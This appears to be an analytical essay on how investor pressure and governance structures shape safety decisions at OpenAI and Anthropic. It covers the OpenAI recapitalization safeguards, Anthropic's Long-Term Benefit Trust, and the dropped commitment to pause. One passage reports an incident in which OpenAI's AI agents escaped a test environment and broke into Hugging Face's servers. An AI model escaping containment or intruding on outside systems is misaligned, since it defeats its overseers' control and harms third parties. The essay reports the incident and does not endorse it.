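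Delaware and California could block the restructuring, because state attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". She worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

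Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and lawyers from several nonprofits wrote open letters under the name Not For Private Gain, urging the attorneys general to block the plan. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Obsolete quotes Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift, who argued that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". He concluded that the real purpose was to overrule the nonprofit's mandate. But OpenAI had written to Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

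In May 2025 OpenAI backed down and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits its own prompting and Bonta's. The investors' deadlines probably helped too, because they gave leverage over OpenAI to any regulator who could cause a delay, as well as to the investors. OpenAI needed a new structure by the end of the year to collect all of SoftBank's money, so a lawsuit from either state could have cost it billions of dollars even if OpenAI eventually won.

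### The new shareholders

The recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. At those values, the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion.

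This exchange gave the nonprofit a much larger interest in ordinary commercial success. It had reportedly owned about 2% of the old business and was entitled to all profit above the investors' caps. While investors were still below their caps, a $100 billion rise in OpenAI's value would have been worth about $2 billion to the nonprofit, compared with $26 billion under its new 26% stake.

The warrant could strengthen the nonprofit's financial interest in a particular launch. Suppose that near the end of the 15 years OpenAI is worth $4.9 trillion, and a launch would lift it past $5 trillion. The launch would add about $26 billion to the value of the nonprofit's existing shares, and the warrant might add hundreds of billions more. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the nonprofit's decisions about model releases, which it now has the power to stop.

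### The safeguards

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between California Attorney General Bonta's office and the nonprofit sets out most of the nonprofit's powers. Delaware obtained very similar terms. In return, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, OpenAI Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Obsolete describes the removal power as exclusive too, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments. Not For Private Gain explains that under the PBC's charter, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

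That vote would be hard to win against the nonprofit's wishes. The nonprofit held 26%, so the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their combined 74%. On a board of eight, they could remove two directors a year, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Removing directors becomes easier as the nonprofit's stake shrinks, and by 2026 the stake had fallen to about 22.5%.

Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more OpenAI Class N stock, to create most other shares that carry a vote for directors, or to alter its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the OpenAI Class N holder for harm. Paragraph 7 does not require approval for borrowing or long-term orders for computing power, so it gives the nonprofit no veto when OpenAI's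 managers take on obligations that make a future pause much more expensive.

The nonprofit's directors can also give up the OpenAI Class N stock, but they must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

Paragraph 8 is a stronger protection. The PBC's charter exempts safety and security decisions from the balancing that Delaware law otherwise requires. In those decisions, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If Birch, the invented developer that was short of cash, had this rule, its board could not release an untested model to save its owners $830 million. The rule also forbids directors from considering what the nonprofit would gain from its warrant, since the nonprofit is a stockholder.

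Money can still influence the decision indirectly. A director who believes that keeping OpenAI at the frontier makes humanity safer can treat the financial cost of a delay as harm to the mission, which the rule allows. It is also unclear which decisions count as "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, and a decision about how much computing power to give safety researchers might or might not count.

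Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework permits the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases something reckless, but the committee could still halt a release under those lowered requirements.

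The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, though he may attend the PBC board's meetings and see the information its directors receive. A September 2024 resolution sets out the committee's detailed powers, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. Not For Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company with thousands of employees unless OpenAI gave the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

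California can take disputes about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. An attorney general who learns of a breach can therefore act on it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could act when the company broke its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. But California also has an interest in OpenAI's growth. The memorandum opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue the company will bring, and its first numbered paragraph keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Obsolete reports that OpenAI executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed. Altman later said he had assured Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued.

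### Two boards with almost the same members

When the recapitalization took effect, the nonprofit had nine directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, the nonprofit's board would have to remove them, and eight of its nine members would be voting on whether to remove themselves. Hedley told Obsolete that this greatly weakens the power to hire and fire.

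Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the problem less severe because directors, in their role at the nonprofit, owe a legal duty to the mission, and an attorney general can act if they betray it. He called the outcome better than he had expected. His argument is sound up to a point, but the attorney general would have to show that a director had put the company's interests first, and directors who serve both the nonprofit and the company can usually give a reason that fits either role.

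To manage the overlap between the two boards, the memorandum required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who did not sit on the PBC's board. Two such directors would still be a small minority of the nonprofit's board. The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, given by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

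The PBC's board must also have a majority of independent directors, but the board judges who is independent. Altman, as an employee, does not qualify. Obsolete points to possible conflicts for three more of the eight directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work. If those three did not count as independent, only four of the eight would, one short of a majority.

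### Is the control real?

Much of the disagreement about the settlement comes from comparing it with different things. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Mission first | At best, mission balanced against profit | Mission only |
| Other business decisions | Mission first | At best, mission balanced against profit | Mission balanced against profit |
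| Nonprofit's role | Direct control of the business | Minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| AGI, once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

The nonprofit lost a great deal in the move from the capped-profit structure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history because the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. He thinks its control alone should have been worth 20% to 40% of the company. Obsolete argues that the settlement largely gave OpenAI what it had wanted from the start, though the press and public treated it as a victory for the plan's opponents.

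Another, less flattering explanation for the nonprofit's continued control is that it protects the board from outside investors. In February 2025, three months before the retreat, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain points out that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's special shares protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. That protection could be as useful to directors who want to keep their seats as to those who want to delay a dangerous model.

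The gains over the December 2024 plan are substantial, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges, though it still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It values the committee's approval rights most. Those rights do not depend on the nonprofit's directors dismissing one another, and an attorney general can go to court if the rights are misused. The critics are therefore right that the power to appoint directors adds little while the same people sit on both boards, but they underrate the rule for safety decisions.

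Another gain is that the PBC must use the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start assisting it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. But the promise is absent from the PBC's corporate charter, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

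None of these terms affects the employee pressure that defeated the board in November 2023. Employees still own shares and can still threaten to leave, and they now hold ordinary stock with no cap on its value. The committee does have one advantage over the old board, because it can stop a single release without removing the chief executive, and stopping a release might provoke a smaller revolt.

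### The first year under the new structure

The memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of other PBCs. OpenAI has also published accounts of particular risks. In August 2026 its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed an incident the company had revealed the previous month, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The paper also discussed early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors them in use.

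Since the recapitalization, OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety. It is weaker evidence about the nonprofit's powers, because the report attributes the choice to OpenAI and not to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have ordered the decision, or managers may have acted first because they expected the committee to object. Managers may also have had their own reasons, which could have led to the same decision at a company without such a committee.

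The committee can judge a model only on the information it receives, and two disputes in 2026 concerned the people who produce that information. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained.

The other dispute began on 1 October, when the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had violated its protocols. A week later the three published a letter denying wrongdoing. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

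ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives Korbak's and Balesni's accounts. Korbak said he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

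OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company that gives outside evaluators access needs rules about confidential material, and employees can break such rules with good intentions. But OpenAI did not explain what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too open with an evaluator.

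Neither account shows that investors played any part. The dismissals still matter to the credibility of OpenAI's pledges, because outsiders learned from former employees that the Superalignment team had not received the computing power it was promised. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, breaches will be harder to detect, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

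### Postponing the stock-market listing

Many investors had expected OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026. On 11 September Altman ruled that out, telling Fortune's editor-in-chief that, because of recent events in AI safety, it "would be an ill-advised moment to go public". He said he was happy to work on safety and alignment "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

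Altman also defended the nonprofit structure, which his company had tried to dismantle less than two years earlier. He said OpenAI had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time" for moments like this one, when it must make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders.

Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its public listing. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, cites a June *New York Times* report that the company was already leaning towards 2027. A top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets. OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face incident until July, so the incident cannot explain why the company first leaned towards waiting, though it may have confirmed a decision that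 stock market conditions already favoured.

The postponement spares OpenAI some pressure for now, because it will not have to explain a paused model to public shareholders or see its share price fall when it announces a pause. Staying private also keeps a higher threshold for shareholder lawsuits over its public benefit. At a company value of $500 billion, shareholders need to hold $10 billion of shares to sue. But Altman has only deferred the listing, and early investors and employees still want to sell their shares eventually.

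### Musk's lawsuit and the rights of donors

Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a money-making business behind his back. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to reject his claims. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late.

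The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the court as dismissing the claims of "breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment" as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and the judge suggested an appeal would be hard to win.

Because the deadline decided the case, the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes two other questions the jury did not reach: whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the alleged breach, and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

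The verdict therefore shows how easily donors can miss their chance to enforce a founding promise, not that they have no right to enforce one. Fortune gives the time limit as three years, and Musk filed his federal case in August 2024. By August 2021, three years before he filed, OpenAI had already operated a profit-making arm for more than two years and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. If Musk had sued in 2019, however, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that the caps protected its mission. When a company departs from a promise in small steps, a donor may have little harm to show at first and may be too late to sue once the harm is clear.

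A donor also has less power than an investor while the relationship lasts. Musk had no shares to vote and no contract that turned his gifts into debt if OpenAI changed its structure. He could stop giving, but OpenAI then found investors who could supply far more money. Few other donors could have paid for a lawsuit like his, and his ownership of a competing AI developer made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

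Attorneys general are in a stronger position than donors because they supervise charities and can act before a transaction closes. Donors can't make them sue, though. Bonta declined to join Musk's case in April 2025, and he and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI instead. Within about a year of the start of Jennings's review, they had secured the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and its committee's power to halt a release, while Musk won nothing in more than two years of litigation.

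## Anthropic while it was funded by private investors, 2021 to 2026

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They put no cap on what investors could earn, and incorporated it as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that this status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The first charter stated the company's purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later reworded this to refer to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

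Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, explains why the founders thought a flexible board was not enough. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but members of the public have no contract with an AI developer and can't charge it for the risks it creates. Directors answer only to stockholders, so Anthropic created a stockholder with no money at stake.

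### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In May 2023, as it closed a $450 million funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. The shares carry almost no claim on profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove directors, at first one of five, then two, then three.

The last step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It came in November 2024, which implies that Anthropic reached $6 billion around March of that year, when Amazon invested $2.75 billion. Under this schedule, the trustees could choose most of the board sooner if Anthropic raised money faster.

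*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the trustees work. All three writers had advised Anthropic on the trust's design. The company picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the chief executive and the board. The trustees can ask the company for information, but it may withhold customers' secrets or refuse a request whose burden clearly outweighs its benefit.

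The trustees can only choose directors who might halt a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one itself. Those directors owe the same duties to stockholders as the rest of the board, which is one reason Israel told anxious investors and customers in November 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter, found only a right to advance notice of certain decisions, and the trust would have to act on that notice through its directors.

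### How slowly the trust filled its seats

| Director | When the trust could first fill the seat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent | September 2023, as planned | Elected May 2024, resigned May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | July 2024 | Elected May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | November 2024 | Joined February 2026 |
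| Vas Narasimhan, head of the drugmaker Novartis | After the board grew beyond five seats | Elected April 2026 |

The trust had the right to choose a majority from November 2024 but did not have one until April 2026. (Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't mention the trust, and loops inferred its role by elimination.) The majority lasted about a month, until Kreps left. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. If the two halves had disagreed, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, because the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

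The seat was still empty in early October. Anthropic had meanwhile prepared to sell shares to the public, submitting a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June, according to Anthropic (2026).

Even a full set of three trust directors on the five-member board might have lacked the votes to approve some decisions on their own. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director whom preferred stockholders elect, and three of five directors is only 60%. An unpublished agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any concerned safety.

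The trustees were slow to replace departing members too. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano the following April. Neither had a successor by June 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but a trustee who may later take a job there is not entirely disinterested. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

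By late October the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs. None of them made his career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members can judge whether managers are honest and competent, but would need others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

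The trust often did not use its main power, which was to appoint people. There may be good reasons for the delays. Few people are qualified, willing and free of conflicts, and a careless appointment would have been worse than an empty seat. No public record shows that the trust's directors lost a vote because a seat was empty.

### Who could overrule the trust

Anthropic's stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" but did not publish the majorities it required. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, wrote in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees easily.

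He then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and quoted the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could amend the trust's powers in two ways, both of which became harder in November 2025.

| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1, founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 1, preferred stock from the first funding round | Majority | 50% |
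| Route 1, all other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 2, all stock with a general vote | 75% | 85% |

The first route required all three groups to agree, so investors could not use it without both the founders and the backers of the 2021 round, who included Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of AI safety research. The second route required 85% of the general vote but not the agreement of each group, so the founders could have blocked it on their own only if they held more than 15%. Otherwise, a nearly unanimous group of investors could have acted without them. Stein-Perlman could not work out the holdings from public information, though he came to think the thresholds were reasonable.

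If the founders did hold more than 15%, impatient investors couldn't have abolished the trust over the founders' objections, but the two groups could have abolished it together if the founders had changed their minds.

The charter also required three-quarters of the board to approve such an amendment. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three. The trust's appointees could therefore block an amendment, but the requirement may not have covered every way of changing the trust. Morley and colleagues describe a process in which a supermajority of stockholders is enough to change it. When loops examined the charter as amended in September 2026, it contained no clause letting stockholders override the trust, which suggested that any such clause was in a separate trust agreement that outsiders could not read.

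*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October 2026, among the 33 exhibits to its stock-market filing. For more than three years before that, Anthropic had cited the trust as a reason to believe its promises while keeping secret how the company's owners could dissolve it. Outsiders could not rely on the hidden terms, even if they were strong.

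Stein-Perlman also worried about who could sue the trustees. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Someone later told him that this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He called this good news, though he had not verified it. It is partly reassuring, but the company and its stockholders also have the most to gain from passive trustees, and they have much more reason to sue over a needless pause than over a dangerous launch.

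Anthropic replied to such criticism that nobody had tried anything like the trust before. A first design might contain serious mistakes, so someone had to be able to correct it, and the required majorities rose as the company gained experience and the stakes grew. Jesse Fried went further in an interview for Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, where he argued that the stockholders' "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable.

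Fried's argument gives good reason to expect the company to survive a dispute, but little reason to expect a costly pause, since a long one might lead investors to use the switch. Fried also conceded that nobody has tested the arrangement. The trust has never publicly opposed the company's managers. Its contribution to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a short closing commentary.

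### Large investors without votes

Anthropic's other, simpler protection was that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, according to Israel in 2024. They therefore could not elect directors, and their shares did not count towards the majority needed to change the trust. Each held less than 15% of the company. Amazon later agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo.

Non-voting stock proved useful when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an Anthropic investor, went bankrupt. FTX had bought much of the preferred stock that Anthropic sold in 2022, and in 2024 FTX's estate sold a stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts. The shares carried no vote, so the new owners, whom Anthropic might not have chosen, gained no say over the board. Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift describes control passing to the highest bidder, which could not happen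 in this sale.

Investors without votes can still set conditions on their money. By 2026 Amazon had promised up to $33 billion, some of it payable only when Anthropic reached milestones. Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets when it published the contracts, so outsiders can't calculate what a three-month delay would cost. But if a delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding from Google as well as sales.

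In March 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or about $3.8 billion a year if Anthropic used the full amount. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it each quarter, so a pause in releasing new models would not immediately use up its cash, but the debt would keep growing while the company had nothing new to sell.

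Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, foresaw the problem in 2024, when he told TIME that Anthropic's priority was to keep up at the frontier. He asked what its board would do when staying there required money from a big technology company on unwelcome terms. Issuing shares without votes does not settle that question, because an investor can still attach terms to its money.

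### The promise to pause

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards, including protection against theft and tests before release. If Anthropic's models became capable enough for a higher level before the company had that level's safeguards, it would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards were ready.

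The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and the trustees could not veto the change.

Anthropic kept its commitment to pause training when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. The new version defined specific capabilities, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons, and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it would restrict the model and not train a more capable one.

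Under a new exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without comparable ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore partly conditional on its rivals' safeguards 16 months before the company dropped the promise.

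The revisions of 2025 were narrower. In March Anthropic divided some of its capability thresholds more finely. On 14 May it dropped the requirement that third-level security stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusually wide access to its systems. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model needed them but could not rule this out.

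That release counts partly in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic accepted extra safeguards on uncertain evidence, as a cautious company should, but it had made the standard easier to meet a week earlier. A developer can weaken a promise to pause without mentioning pauses, by lowering the safeguards it needs to avoid one.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and outside experts review some of them. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under this rule, Anthropic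 could continue development whenever its leaders judged that it was not ahead, however dangerous its models were.

### Money and policy on one timeline

| Date | Funding | Governance and safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million from Tallinn and others | Anthropic incorporates as a PBC |
| 2022 | $580 million, mostly from FTX's founder and his colleagues | |
| May 2023 | $450 million from Google, Salesforce and others | Charter creates Class T stock |
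| September 2023 | Amazon invests a first $1.25 billion | First promise to pause |
| March 2024 | Amazon invests $2.75 billion | |
| October 2024 | | Pause kept, with an exception for reckless rivals |
| November 2024 | Amazon commits another $4 billion | Trust gains the right to choose a majority |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $61.5 billion | Capability thresholds divided |
| May 2025 | | Security standard narrowed, then Claude Opus 4 released |
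| September 2025 | $13 billion, at $183 billion | |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia commit up to $15 billion | Changing the trust becomes harder |
| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion, at $380 billion | |
| 24 February 2026 | | Unilateral promise to pause dropped |
| April 2026 | Amazon and Google commit up to $65 billion more | Trust's choices become a majority |
| May 2026 | New round, at $965 billion | Kreps resigns, ending the majority |

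### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to build some safeguards for the most capable models alone, such as security that could withstand attacks by a determined state. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on.

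Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned a promise when it became expensive to keep, as the title *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* implies. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR had a different concern, telling TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

No public evidence shows that any investor in Anthropic's $30 billion February round asked it to drop the promise. Anthropic dropped it twelve days after announcing the round, but that timing is weak evidence of investor pressure. From September 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic announced new money about once every four months, so almost any policy change would have fallen near a funding round. The February investors had also committed their money while the old promise was in force, and Amazon and Google had no votes to demand a change. Google's revenue targets and Amazon's latest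 milestones date from April, two months too late to be a direct cause.

Anthropic was not running out of cash either, unlike the invented developer Birch. By Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, it still had most of the $141 billion it had raised. Investors may have influenced the decision less directly. Anthropic was planning to order more computing power than it could pay for without further investment, and few people would finance computing power that Anthropic might stop using for a year. The founders and employees were large shareholders, so they would have felt some of this pressure even if no investor contacted them.

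Competition fits the new policy better. Anthropic dropped the promise that would have let rivals overtake it but kept those that would not, such as publishing reports. The 2024 exception shows that its managers had been worrying about reckless rivals for well over a year. If Anthropic had lost interest in safety, it would have had less reason to keep a detailed list of what all developers should do together.

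Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise to pause in 2023. It hoped others would follow, and they partly did. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework within three months, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy the following year. Legislation was supposed to come next, but mostly did not. California passed a statute in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety policies, but it does not require anyone to pause. By 2026 a pause would have cost Anthropic much more than in 2023, and there was less hope that others would pause too.

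Anthropic's claim that it had learned what works is the hardest for outsiders to test. Anthropic is right about the evidence, because Claude Opus 4 showed that a company may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But uncertainty about danger is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic could have replaced the old threshold with a better one and kept the commitment to pause. Its argument that some safeguards are impossible for one company is stronger, but it too justifies dropping the commitment only if continuing to compete matters more than having the safeguards. The change of view therefore depended on Anthropic's judgement about competition.

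Competition in the absence of regulation is the best of the three explanations. Investors intensified this competition by financing every leading developer at once. The trust offered little visible resistance. On 24 February, it had chosen three of the six directors, although it had been entitled for 15 months to choose a majority.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

That same week, Anthropic refused to give up two other restrictions. In July 2025 it had won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million, but its terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February, the day the new scaling policy appeared, and gave him until that Friday to agree.

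Amodei refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to the many businesses that work for the military. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Anthropic kept both restrictions while some investors, according to Reuters, were urging it to calm the dispute. The contract was small for a company that had just raised $30 billion, but the threatened loss was large. If investors had captured Anthropic, it would likely have given way here too. The people in control were evidently willing to risk a lot of money for at least some promises, so V in the earlier inequality was not zero.

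The refusal also had commercial benefits. It won Anthropic praise from its staff and the public, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. In May investors valued the company at more than twice the February figure. Amodei could not have counted on any of this when he refused, but giving in would also have hurt a company that markets itself as the responsible developer.

The two decisions of that week differ in how they affected Anthropic's position in the race. Turning down a customer does not slow the training of the next model, even if a competitor takes the business, as OpenAI did within hours. A pause would have given rivals time to build better models, and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise one unilaterally.

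## Anthropic as a listed company, from November 2026

Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated the day before in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold about 980 million shares and raised roughly $81 billion, which *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) describes as the largest initial public offering on record. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November and closed that day at just over $97. They fell back near $83 on Friday and then recovered to $88.91.

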